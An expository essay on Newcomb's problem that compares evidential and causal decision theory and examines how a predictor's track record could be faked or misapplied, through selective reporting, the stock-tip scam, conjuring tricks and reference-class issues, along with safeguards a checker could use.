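People who switch may not accept EDT, but one argument against switching starts from their own judgment. In this argument, a perfect predictor's forecasts pass through a machine that reverses one in 10,000 of them at random. In 9,999 games out of 10,000 the machine does nothing, and the switcher already agrees that one-boxing is then better, by $999,000. In the remaining game two-boxing is better, by $1,001,000. Weighted by their probabilities, these advantages are about $998,900 for one-boxing and $100 for two-boxing.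 A person who would take one box with the machine off therefore has an overwhelming reason to do so with it on. The argument doesn't apply to someone who would take both boxes even with the machine off.

The illusion is probably an exaggerated respect for certainty, since Ahmed cites the 1953 paper in which Maurice Allais criticized the standard theory of choice under risk. In the usual version of Allais's example, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both, so holding both preferences violates expected utility theory. Anyone who thinks these preferences are reasonable could also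 reject the weighting in the argument about the machine, but they would have to explain why a one-in-10,000 chance of a reversal should outweigh almost a million dollars.

Switchers also face a practical difficulty because their choice depends on whether the predictor is perfect, which a record of correct predictions can't establish. After 100 correct predictions, a switcher who initially gave perfection a 1 percent probability, and spread the rest evenly over all lower accuracies, would be about 50 percent confident that the predictor was perfect and so that the reason for one-boxing applied.

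The perfect case may still deserve separate treatment, and Hubin and Ross (1985) devoted a paper to it, *Newcomb's perfect predictor*. If the predictor is certain to be right, two of the four outcomes have no chance of occurring. You know that you won't leave with nothing, or with the $1,001,000 that the two-boxer appears to be tempting you with, so you seem to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

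But a two-boxer claims only that, as with Ann, a one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes, in which case the predictor would have been wrong. The two-boxer can say this without promising you $1,001,000. Even if you are certain that the predictor was in fact right, you can't refute the claim without a reason to think that the prediction would have been different if the choice had been different.

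Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* describes a case that might seem to supply such a reason. A traveler comes to what looks like an enormous mirror, pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure on the other side is an exact double who does whatever the traveler does. The traveler wonders whether he has twice the power he thought he had. If he does, it is because the symmetry guarantees that the double would match whatever he did. Never having seen the double fail to match him would not be enough to give him that power.

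A reason of that kind doesn't require a perfect predictor either. If a predictor could see the future but misread it one time in a hundred, your choice would still affect what it saw, and so what it put in the box, and even CDT would recommend taking one box. If a perfect predictor worked from psychology alone, CDT would still recommend taking two. The recommendations differ because of how the prediction depends on the choice, not because of how accurate the predictor is.

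Ahmed's conclusion therefore seems right for the usual prizes. With other prizes, a very small difference in accuracy can change even EDT's recommendation. If the transparent box held $999,900, the break-even accuracy would be 0.99995. EDT would recommend one-boxing for a perfect predictor and two-boxing for one with an accuracy of 0.9999. In each case, the recommended choice would have an expected payoff of $1,000,000, against $999,900 for the other. This is the ordinary break-even threshold, but it is so high that a checker would need a much longer record of correct predictions. By Laplace's rule, it would take about 20,000 straight successes for each choice before the average accuracy passed the threshold.

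## How selection and cheating can produce a perfect record

Those calculations apply only to an honest and complete record. A predictor with no skill can have a perfect record if someone chose which games to report, invented the games, or tampered with the boxes. Asking for a longer record often doesn't help, because many of these methods can produce as many successes as the checker wants.

### Choosing which games to report

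The easiest way to produce a perfect record is to hide the failures. A guesser who is right half the time needs about 200 games to collect the 100 successes of Yudkowsky's Omega. In Kiplinger's *Beware Investment-Newsletter Hype*, a columnist explains how to do this with an ordinary stock portfolio. The columnist could advertise a profit of more than 200 percent by imagining $600,000 in each of a few winning picks and not mentioning the losing ones. The columnist could also quote the portfolio's performance as of a date when it was ahead of its benchmark, although it had since fallen behind.

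Almost any guesser can get a winning record by choosing when to stop. Someone who tosses a coin for every forecast has a 92 percent chance of having more right than wrong at some point in the first 100 games, and can stop there. A perfect record takes longer, because a guesser who starts a new record after every mistake needs 2,046 games on average to get ten successes in a row. But if the record begins with the predictor's first game and has no gaps, stopping after the tenth success does little to weaken the evidence, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first ten games right.

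Another method is to start with many guessers and present the luckiest. If 1,024 people each guess ten times, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is right every time. That person may sincerely believe they can predict, and a checker who looks for dishonesty will find none.

In the stock-tip fraud, a single forecaster is certain to produce a perfect record. The fraudster writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a stock index will rise that week and half that it will fall. The next week, the fraudster writes only to the 512 people who received the correct tip, and again splits the predictions evenly. After ten weeks, one reader has received ten correct tips in a row, and the fraudster asks that reader for money for the eleventh. Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008), in *Predictions About the Prediction Scam*, describe a version with 32 people and a series of sports events.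 They expected the fraud to move to email, where the wait between events would give spam filters time to block the sender. A fraudster could avoid the wait by putting all the predictions in one message, and 1,024 different messages would cover every possible outcome of ten events.

Every tip the reader received arrived before the event, and the reader can confirm that each one was right. But the fraudster sent 2,046 tips in all, and exactly half were wrong. The reader would have to see other people's letters to discover that.

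Nozick's version of the problem has the same weakness, even though his being has often predicted your own choices, which seems like better evidence than a stranger's report. If a being guessed at random which of two options each of 1,024 people would choose, and dropped each person after its first mistake, an average of one person would remain after ten rounds. That person would have seen the being predict all ten of their choices correctly.

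These methods differ greatly in how much work a long record takes:

| Method | Ten successes | 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the failures | about 20 games | about 200 games |
| Drop each person after a mistake | 1,024 people | 10³⁰ people |
| Start again after each mistake | 2,046 games | 3 × 10³⁰ games |

A record of 100 successes therefore rules out a lucky guesser and the stock-tip fraud, but hardly counts against someone who hides failures.

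### Turning away the hard cases

A predictor may also play only when it is confident. Suppose it declines half the applicants and is right about all the others. It might have been wrong about everyone it declined, or right about all of them, so its accuracy over all applicants could be from 50 to 100 percent. More generally, if it declines a share d of the applicants and is right about a share a of the rest, its accuracy over all applicants is between (1 − d)a and (1 − d)a + d.

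The bound applies separately to each choice, and a predictor can do much worse on one than on the other. For example, a predictor might have 100 applicants, of whom 60 would take one box and 40 would take both. It accepts 48 of the one-boxers and 2 of the two-boxers, and predicts all 50 correctly. Over all applicants, its accuracy could be as low as 80 percent for one-boxers and 5 percent for two-boxers. These add up to 0.85, but EDT recommends one-boxing only if the sum is more than 1.001.

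A filter like this does no harm if you have passed through it too. If the predictor examined you in the same way as the other applicants and then agreed to play, you belong to the group it has always been right about. Its possible errors with the people it turned away don't matter to you. You would only need the wider figure if you wanted to know how the predictor would do with everyone. (You may still be unlike the other people it accepted, but that can happen with a completely honest record.)

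This holds only if the predictor applies the filter before it knows the result and holds you to the same standard as everyone else. The victim of the stock-tip fraud has passed a filter ten times, but the filter sorted people by whether the previous tips had come true, so passing it is no evidence about the eleventh tip. Similarly, someone who deletes unsuccessful games can't decide whether to delete yours until you've played it.

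### Why more successes may not help

Bayes' rule shows how much damage a small suspicion can do. Before seeing any games, you give a probability of 0.1 percent to a perfect predictor, and 1 percent to a filtered record, one that would look perfect whatever happened and says nothing about you. The remaining 98.9 percent goes to a guesser with an honest record. (These are the only possibilities in the example, so it leaves out predictors with moderate skill.)

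The perfect predictor and the filter are both certain to produce ten successes. The guesser produces them once in 1,024 times. The probability of a perfect predictor after ten successes is therefore

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.989/1,024),

or about 8.4 percent. As the number of successes grows, the last term in the denominator shrinks to nothing and the probability approaches 0.001/0.011, which is 9.1 percent. It can't go any higher.

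| Successes | Perfect predictor | Filtered record | Guesser | Average accuracy for you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 0.512 |
| 10 | 8.4% | 83.6% | 8.1% | 0.542 |
| 20 | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.01% | 0.545 |

After these successes, you can almost rule out the guesser, but you can't tell the perfect predictor from the filter, because both would produce the same perfect record. You started out thinking a filter was ten times as likely as a perfect predictor, and you will still think so after a billion successes.

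Even so, EDT recommends one-boxing with the usual prizes. If the record is filtered, you have no reason to expect the forecast about you to beat a coin toss, so your average accuracy is one-half plus half the probability of a perfect predictor. At the ceiling that is about 0.545, which makes one-boxing worth $545,000 and two-boxing $456,000. With Mackie's smaller prize of $10,000, the break-even accuracy is 0.55, and no number of successes can raise your average accuracy that high. Even at the ceiling, two-boxing is worth about $90 more.

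Changing how games enter the record does help. If the checker picks ten new players herself and counts every result, the filter no longer guarantees success, and whoever used it has to guess. Ten successes in these games raise the probability of a perfect predictor from 8.4 percent to 98.9 percent, whereas ten more successes recorded the old way would have raised it to 9.1 percent.

### Invented records

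Some records are invented without any games being played. Shafir and Tversky made one up for the experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). As Neal describes it, 40 participants had spent much of a 40-minute session answering questions about prisoners' dilemmas. Each then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analyzed those answers to predict the participant's last choice. One box contained 20 points, and the other contained either 250 points or nothing. The participants also read the success rates quoted earlier, and 65 percent of them took only one box.

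The instructions had participants tell the person in charge what they wanted before pressing a key to see the points, so that the program couldn't change its guess afterwards. This protected them against a late change to the box, but the program's record could still have been false. *Thinking through uncertainty* connects such choices with "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something that has already happened. Neal thinks the participants apparently believed the claim, and may not have thought it worth questioning with only about a dollar at stake. He guesses that the experimenters put the 250 points in the box every time, to avoid controversy.

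Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. It correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule and measured its accuracy using the same 40 people, so Neal says the figures are probably too high. When many rules are tried, the best one can look accurate by luck. A rule that guesses at random has only about a 1 in 120 chance of being right about 28 or more of 40 people, but if you try 100 unrelated random rules, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one will do so well. Several dozen questions provide plenty of rules to try. The remedy is to choose the rule first and then test it on new people. Neal thinks it plausible that a rule of this sort could predict somewhat better than chance.

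Neal also points out that an honest predictor may have to deceive people at first. His category-based predictor needs to know how often the people in each category take one box. It can't rely on asking them, because people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act with real money in front of them. It has to watch them choose while they believe that it is accurate, but it can't be accurate until it has collected this information. Neal suggests that it fake the evidence of its accuracy, perhaps by bribing people to say that they have already played and that it predicted their choices correctly.

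Once the predictor knows how people choose, it can make real forecasts. It may still need to show false evidence to the first few real players, but their games give later players genuine evidence. Eventually the predictor is as accurate as it claims, and players believe the claim because of a true record. The predictor may be able to avoid lying by telling its first players that nobody knows its accuracy and publishing the figure as it improves. But its early data would then come from people facing a different problem from the one later players face, and they might choose differently.

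So proof of an early forgery doesn't show a checker that the later games are false, but it does give her a reason to discard everything up to a stated date and ask what changed then. Neal's predictor might have to offer guarantees of authenticity, since anyone who learned how it began would suspect that it was still faking.

A cheat who asks enough people can easily find witnesses to bribe. If one person in ten would lie for the money on offer, a cheat who approaches 100 people will find about ten who agree, and the checker will meet only those ten. By contrast, ten strangers chosen at random would all be willing to lie only once in ten billion times.

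### The predictor as a conjuror

Even if the games are real and the players honest, the predictor could be cheating instead of predicting. The post *Is Omega Impossible?*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares Omega with a stage magician. Millions of people have seen a card with their own signature turn up in an envelope that was apparently sealed beforehand. They don't conclude that the magician foresaw the card. The envelope may have a slit in the back, and Omega could likewise have a way to move the million into or out of the box after the player has chosen. In the comments, the post's author calls 100 correct predictions out of 100 "PATHETIC evidence" that Omega isn't a con man. Even if Omega were right only 75 percent of the time, he would suspect a clever con man of imitating the limits of a real predictor.

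A good conjuror and a perfect predictor would both get 100 out of 100, so the count isn't enough to tell them apart. The author also has reason to think a conjuror more likely from the start, because there have been many conjurors and no known Omegas. Others in the discussion reply that the problem stipulates an honest Omega, and that a theory of choice should handle one however rare. That is a fair reply for decision theorists, but it doesn't help someone who has to find out whether the stipulation is true.

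The author would take one box because he expects a trick. If he doesn't know how it works, he assumes that Omega will perform it on him as it did on everyone else, so he would have to take only the opaque box to get the million. He would take both only if he understood the trick well enough to beat it.

CDT gives the same advice as EDT if the predictor fills the box after you choose, because your choice then causes the million to be there. Price and Liu (2018) point out more generally, in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, that the two theories agree on one-boxing if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box. According to them, the idea that the causal facts may not be what they seem goes back to Nozick's original paper.

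A slight suspicion of cheating can change CDT's recommendation. As already calculated, with the usual prizes CDT favors one-boxing if there is more than one chance in a thousand that your choice determines the contents. Suppose the Bayesian example also includes a conjuror, with a prior probability of one in 10,000 taken from the guesser's share. At first CDT recommends taking both boxes. After ten successes, the probability of a conjuror is about 0.8 percent, and CDT recommends taking one box by a margin of about $7,300. The recommendation changes because a trick has become more likely, not because of any evidence of the predictor's skill.

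Other forms of cheating lead to different advice. If the earlier winners were the magician's accomplices, their games are no evidence about what will happen in yours. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, according to both theories. Mackie also considers a hypnotist who fills the box first and then makes the player choose to match, so every forecast comes true without anyone touching the box again. In that case you would get more by taking both boxes, if you could resist the hypnosis.

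Price and Liu are more interested in cases without a trick. They discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagines saying "Click!" before opening each envelope in his mail and finding, over several months, that none contains a bill. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it, even though the contents were already fixed, provided he had strong grounds for believing in the pattern and an investigation had found no ordinary reason for it. A hidden slit in the box would be an ordinary reason. Neal mentions that McKay, writing in 2004, also considered whether a present choice could influence an apparently past prediction. McKay found that backward causation raised too many new problems, and turned to the possibility of cheating instead.

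### Safeguards

The checker needs a complete register to guard against selective reporting. The predictor should state in advance how many games it will play and enter each forecast before anyone knows the result. The register should include abandoned games and applicants the predictor declined. It should also cover every predictor who took part, because otherwise the organizers could present only the luckiest guesser.

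Somebody other than the forecaster should keep the record. The Christian Science Monitor's *Straining a sea of ink for advice on investing* describes how Hulbert, the publisher of a financial digest, tracked the results of most well-known investment newsletters. Only five of 27 had beaten an index of the whole US stock market over ten years, and five of 44 over five years. Someone who saw only the advertisements of the successful five would get a much better impression of newsletters. An outside record can also have gaps. For example, a ten-year comparison leaves out any newsletter that closed during those ten years.

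The checker should also pick the players. She can draw them at random from a list the predictor has never seen, which makes it hard for the predictor to use accomplices and impossible for it to choose only easy cases. If the predictor may decline people, she should count how many it declines and find out whether it would accept her.

To rule out late changes, the predictor can give a third party a sealed copy of each forecast before the player starts to deliberate. The third party then compares the copy with what is in the box. It also helps to have someone watch the box. Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* includes Nozick's response to readers' letters, in which Nozick imagines that the opaque box has a transparent far side and that someone has been staring into it for a week before you choose. Nozick was answering a physicist's suggestion that the contents might be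 undetermined until somebody opened the box, but such a witness would also notice a hand putting money in. The player must not be able to see the witness's face, because it might reveal what is in the box.

The test must also guard against cheating by the players. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with solutions, Nozick counted five who recommended cheating. One imagined a device for scanning the boxes, so that the player would never open an empty one. A player who can see the million will take both boxes, which makes a correct forecast wrong. The predictor should also have no contact with the players after it fills the boxes, in case it influences their choices by suggestion.

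Suppose that, after the first ten successes in the example with the conjuror, the checker picks ten more players and the predictor is right about all of them. If nobody guarded the boxes, the probability of a conjuror rises to 9 percent, because picking the players doesn't prevent sleight of hand, and CDT still recommends one box. Seals and witnesses that would stop 99 conjurors out of 100 bring that probability down to just under 0.1 percent, and CDT then recommends both boxes. The probability of a perfect predictor is now about 99 percent, so EDT recommends one box even more strongly than before. In this example, the two theories conflict only once safeguards have made a trick unlikely enough.

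According to the LessWrong post, any estimate of Omega's reliability must leave a great deal of room for tricks that the checker hasn't thought of. On that view, nobody can be sure of having stopped 99 conjurors out of 100. This objection is hard to answer if the predictor is much cleverer than the checker. It is less of a problem with a human predictor, and the checker would be wise to ask a professional magician to inspect the room.

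### Why a coin toss can't assign the choices

Random assignment is the usual way to prevent selection effects, because it makes the groups being compared alike on average in everything but the assignment. A checker might hope to compare one-boxers with two-boxers this way, by tossing a coin to decide which choice to tell each player to make.

But a predictor's skill depends on the connection between what people are like and what they choose. The coin breaks that connection, so the predictor would have to forecast the coin instead. Suppose a predictor understands people perfectly and expects 70 percent of the players to take one box. Because the coin ignores what players are like, the predictor will expect one-boxing from about 70 percent of those assigned to one box and about 70 percent of those assigned to both. It will be right for about 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the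 second. These figures add up to 100 percent, as they would for a guesser. Under Nozick's rule, a predictor that foresaw the use of a coin would leave every opaque box empty, and everyone assigned to one box would get nothing.

Coin tosses are still useful for deciding who plays and for testing whether a player's choice changes the contents of a box that has already been filled. For that test, the checker should assign choices by coin without warning. If the contents matched the coin in 20 games out of 20, which would happen by luck about one time in a million, she would have to suspect that somebody was changing the boxes or that the predictor could foresee coin tosses, as Arbital's Omega can. A conjuror who realized what she was doing could avoid detection by leaving the boxes alone in those games.

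## Whether a record about others applies to you

Even an honest, complete and well-guarded record is about other people. To use it, you have to treat yourself as a member of some group it covers, and you may belong to several. You may be an adult, a philosophy student and someone who often changes their mind, and the predictor may be more accurate for some of these groups than for others. Deciding which group to use is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually raise it against defining probabilities as frequencies, but Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief.

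You could use the narrowest group that fits you, but then you would have few games to count. If the record has only three people like you who made a given choice, and the predictor was right about all three, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is 63 percent. You also can't confirm that a group is narrow enough, meaning that no further division of it would change the probability that the predictor is right. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that this condition applies to every possible division of the data, so nobody can verify it with finite data and computation.

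### Condition (k)

Neal makes the step from other people to yourself an explicit condition of the problem. Write C for the event that the prediction is right, A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and taking both, and B for everything you know. His condition (k) is that your own probabilities should satisfy

Pr(C | A₁ and B) = Pr(C | A₂ and B) = R.

B includes the rules of the game, the predictor's published accuracy, and private facts about you, for instance that you live in Paris, have a headache, hated your decision theory course and feel initially inclined to take one box. Under condition (k), none of this should move you away from R. Neal allows small departures and asks only that the condition hold for most players.

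Condition (k) matters because EDT weights each payoff by your own probabilities, given the act and everything else you know, while a record gives the frequencies an outside observer would use. In 1981 the philosopher Ellery Eells separated "Type-A" beliefs, about a randomly selected participant, from "Type-B" beliefs, about the particular person deciding. Counting games supports Type-A beliefs, but you decide with Type-B beliefs, and condition (k) allows you to use the Type-A probability as your Type-B probability.

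By Lewis's formula, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever your two personal accuracies add up to more than 1.001, even if neither equals R.

### How much room is left for exceptions

If a predictor is right for 90 percent of people, you can easily suppose that you are among the 10 percent it gets wrong. Neal observes that this is harder to suppose at 99.99 percent, because you would have to be in a special 0.01 percent.

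Suppose people like you make up a share s of those who make a given choice. Even if all the predictor's errors fell on your group, its error rate for that group could not exceed (1 − R)/s.

| Your group's share | Lowest possible accuracy if R = 0.9 | Lowest possible accuracy if R = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 80% | 99.98% |
| One in 10 | 0% | 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 0% | 99% |
| One in 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

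The predictor's accuracy in your group can fall below the break-even figure only if the group makes up less than about one in five players when R is 0.9, or less than about one in 5,000 when R is 0.9999. Feeling exceptional isn't enough to put you in such a group. If one player in ten feels that way, a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 is still right about at least 99.9 percent of those players.

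This protection depends on the true accuracy being 0.9999, and it takes about 60,000 error-free games to show that. Neal also thinks that only a predictor who simulates your thoughts could be so accurate. A predictor using ordinary statistics could be wrong about many people, so what you know about yourself matters in judging whether its record applies to you.

### A predictor who sorts people into categories

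Neal's realistic predictor relies on the fact that groups of people differ in almost everything. Philosophy students probably differ from the general population in how much they like popcorn, and it would be a coincidence if they one-boxed at exactly the same rate. Broad groups usually contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so the predictor combines several attributes. One category might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no attributes like these make 16 categories. An attribute can help predict the choice without causing it. Height probably has little influence on how people reason about boxes, but a short person is more likely to be a woman, and women may choose differently from men.

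The predictor needs three numbers for each category i. The share of all players in it is wᵢ, and the fraction of them who take one box is qᵢ. The predictor chooses the third number, pᵢ, which is how often it will predict "one box" for people in that category. Its accuracies among one-boxers and two-boxers are then

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. The denominator in the formula for R₁ is the fraction of all players who take one box, and the numerator is the fraction who take one box and were expected to.

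In the earlier two-group example, the groups' shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and their one-boxing rates are 0.05 and 0.55. Setting p₂ = 1 for the smaller group and solving R₁ = R₂ gives p₁ = 0.139, which makes both accuracies 0.770. No choice of p₁ and p₂ makes them equal at a higher value.

Finer categories should allow better predictions, but there are soon too many to measure the rate of one-boxing in each. Twenty attributes give more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of players. Neal suggests a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs, which needs 231 numbers. The predictor could use the model to sort people by their estimated chance of one-boxing, then measure the actual rate in each of a few broad bands with a new sample. The measured rates would be accurate even if the model was wrong.

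### What the philosophy student knew

Within a category, the forecast is independent of the individual's choice. Suppose you know that you are in the example's larger group and that the predictor forecasts "one box" for 13.9 percent of it. Then the million is in your box with probability 0.139 whether you take one box or two. The prediction is right with probability 0.139 if you one-box and 0.861 if you two-box. These add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The published accuracy of 0.770 is still correct, but it doesn't apply to you because you know which group you are in.

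Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story that Neal thinks goes wrong in this way. An oracle called Cassandra, whose predictions are right 99 percent of the time, interviews two contestants before a game show. The first, a single working parent, says that most people who pick one box win the million. She picks one box and wins it, while a group of philosophy students scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The second contestant is their classmate, whom Cassandra asked only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She reasons that she can't change what is in the opaque box, takes both boxes and finds it empty.

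The story is meant to favor one-boxing, but Neal replies that the student could have worked out that the box was empty. She knew what Cassandra had asked, and she could tell from her friends' reactions how philosophy students choose. Her situation was effectively the same as if the box were transparent, and most followers of EDT would take both boxes in that case.

Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and doesn't know what other philosophy students think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what they do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may well consider herself atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without any skill at predicting the rare one who used to work in intelligence.

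Viger and colleagues could answer that they assume Cassandra detects signs of the whole process that leads a particular player to a choice, including any change of mind, so her accuracy isn't supposed to be a fact about philosophy students in general. Her record clearly wouldn't apply if a contestant fell ill just before the broadcast and a friend who had never met Cassandra played instead, and they agree that the friend should take both boxes. Detecting signs of the whole process is a reasonable picture of what a good predictor does, but a single question about someone's degree doesn't seem enough to reveal that process.

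### When your probability should stay at 0.7

Suppose a category predictor's accuracy is known to be 0.7 for both choices. Neal works out that if you don't know your category and have no other relevant information, you should give the predictor a 0.7 chance of being right about you, even if you know every category's size, one-boxing rate and prediction. Not knowing your category is implausible if categories are based on age or height, but plausible if they are based on brain volume or gene variants.

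In the two-group example (with 0.770 in place of 0.7), your choice is evidence about which group you are in, and your group is evidence about the forecast. If you take one box, you are probably in the smaller group, which contains 73.3 percent of all one-boxers and always gets the million. There is a 26.7 percent chance that you are in the larger group, where 13.9 percent get it. Your probability of finding the million is therefore 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139, or 0.770. If you take both boxes, there is an 89.4 percent chance that you are in the larger group, and your probability of finding an empty box is also 0.770.

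You may instead know your category but not how people in it tend to choose. Your choice then tells you something about them. To calculate how much, Neal starts by treating every one-boxing rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in each category, and then rules out the combinations that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. He makes a similar calculation for private facts that the predictor doesn't use, such as having read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while thinking. These are some of his results with two categories, and they are the same for one-boxers and two-boxers:

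| What you know about yourself | Probability that the prediction is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about your category | 0.700 |
| Your category, which has half of all players | 0.700 |
| Your category, which has 80% of all players | 0.717 |
| Your category, which has 20% of all players | 0.631 |
| A private fact shared by 80% of players | 0.735 |
| A private fact shared by 20% of players | 0.562 |

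In the last two rows, you also know your category, and the two categories are equal in size. The figure of 0.562 is low because the predictor's forecast depends on how your whole category chooses, and people with your private trait make up only a fifth of it. In this calculation, their choices initially provide no evidence about how the other four-fifths choose, so your own choice tells you little about the rate the predictor relies on. The figure doesn't mean that anyone has seen the predictor do badly with people like you.

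With the usual prizes, 0.562 is still high enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, which it values at $562,000, compared with $439,000 for two-boxing. Even with Mackie's prize of $10,000, one-boxing is ahead by $240. EDT's advice therefore does not change, although condition (k) has clearly failed.

Strong opinions about how people choose can make the record even less relevant to a player's own case. In Neal's most extreme case, a player's category contains 20 percent of all players. She expects most people to take both boxes, but fewer in her own category than in the other. She knows that the predictor must predict one-boxing for somebody, and that this is more likely to be someone in her category. Her probability that the prediction is right is 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. These add up to 1.056, so EDT still favors one-boxing with the usual prizes. With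 Mackie's prizes, it favors two-boxing, which has an expected value of $8,130, compared with $7,690 for one-boxing.

Neal also proves that certain symmetries restore the figure to exactly 0.7. Roughly, you must have no reason to treat one group differently from another. You must either know that the groups are equal in size or not know which are the large ones. Your beliefs about how people choose must also stay the same if all the group labels are moved round by one place. Both conditions must hold for the predictor's categories and for your private ones. You may think that two-boxing is more common than one-boxing, if you think so equally of every group.

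For example, suppose you know that one private group has 80 percent of the players and the other has 20 percent, but you don't know which is yours. You are 80 percent likely to be in the larger group, so your probability is 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562, which is 0.70. If you learned that you were in the smaller group, it would fall to 0.562.

A real player knows far more than this. Someone brought up in a fringe religion may think it has shaped how they reason, and someone who has just thought of a clever new argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor expected it. Neal's predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that an unusual trait may be common within a category. Neal admits that whether real players would satisfy condition (k) is an empirical question, but says his argument only requires that we can easily imagine them doing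 so.

In the cases above, a player can rely on the published accuracy partly because she doesn't know how the predictor works. But someone checking the predictor wants to find that out. A thorough investigation could confirm that the accuracy is 0.7 for players in general while leaving her with a different figure for herself.

### The same prediction for everyone

Neal's impersonal version of the problem is an extreme case, because the predictor doesn't examine you at all. It estimates what fraction of a population would take one box and makes the same prediction for everyone in it. If the majority would take one box, every opaque box contains the million. Otherwise, every opaque box is empty. Suppose you reliably learn that the fraction is either 80 or 20 percent, but have no idea which.

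If you see yourself as typical, your own choice is evidence of what the majority does. You start by giving each possibility a probability of one-half. People take one box 80 percent of the time if the fraction is 80 percent and 20 percent of the time if it is 20 percent. After you take one box, the probability that most people do so, and that the million is there, is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

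By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the probability that yours is empty is 0.8. Condition (k) therefore holds, and EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But the predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other, so it fails condition (i) completely.

The way a checker groups the games could badly mislead her. Suppose the predictor plays in 1,000 towns of equal size, half with 80 percent one-boxers and half with 20 percent. It fills every opaque box in the first group of towns and leaves every one empty in the second. The combined record shows 80 percent accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers, which looks like skill at judging individuals. But within each town, one-boxers and two-boxers find the same thing in the opaque box. A player who sees a single neighbor's open box therefore knows what is in her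 own. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

In any one town, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so nobody can ask them why they aren't rich. They still expect to be poor, because each takes their own choice as evidence that two-boxers are the majority. Neal uses this case to argue for taking both boxes in the standard problem as well. He concedes that players may find it hard to see themselves as typical, since they know which population they belong to. A class of students who all know each other would be a poor choice of population, so he proposes one such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

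The standard problem may be more like this than it appears. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their food, churches and reading. A predictor with access to restaurant orders, church membership lists or library records could be right 80 percent of the time. You might not know which records it used, or which of the many differences between the two communities affected your choice. When you chose both boxes, you would still have reason to expect one to be empty.

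### Players who know their own odds

Neal's players with randomizing devices also know too much for condition (k) to hold. A player who has set her device to take one box with probability 0.8 already knows that the million is there, so she is certain that the prediction will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Before she runs the device, her overall probability of a correct prediction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the predictor's accuracy for all the players. Neal therefore considers a weaker version of condition (k), in which nothing you know should change your overall probability of a correct prediction, though it may change your probability given a particular choice. This player satisfies the weaker condition, but EDT no longer gives her a reason to take one box, because she expects $1,000 more from taking both, whatever the device tells her to do.

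Some ways of choosing at random leave fewer clues about what you will choose. Neal suggests taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which you are unlikely to know until you add them. A predictor who could follow your thoughts in detail might still know the result beforehand.

### The tickle defense

A player can know the setting on her randomizing device before she acts, and she can already infer from it what the predictor expected. Some philosophers think she can infer the same thing from her own desires and beliefs in any problem of this kind. If they are right, her act is never really evidence about what is in the box.

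The usual example is the smoking lesion. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, but a simple application of EDT implies that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. According to the "tickle defense", the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, which Susan can feel (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking would add no further evidence, so EDT also permits her to smoke.

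The tickle "screens off" the act from the lesion. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that the two are probabilistically independent given the tickle, and that an agent with full knowledge of her beliefs and desires assigns the tickle a probability of 1. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, concluded that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT in general, and so recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey also relied on an agent's ability to anticipate her own choices. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, a later critic, Huttegger, thought that neither of them had adequately explained how the agent gets such complete self-knowledge.

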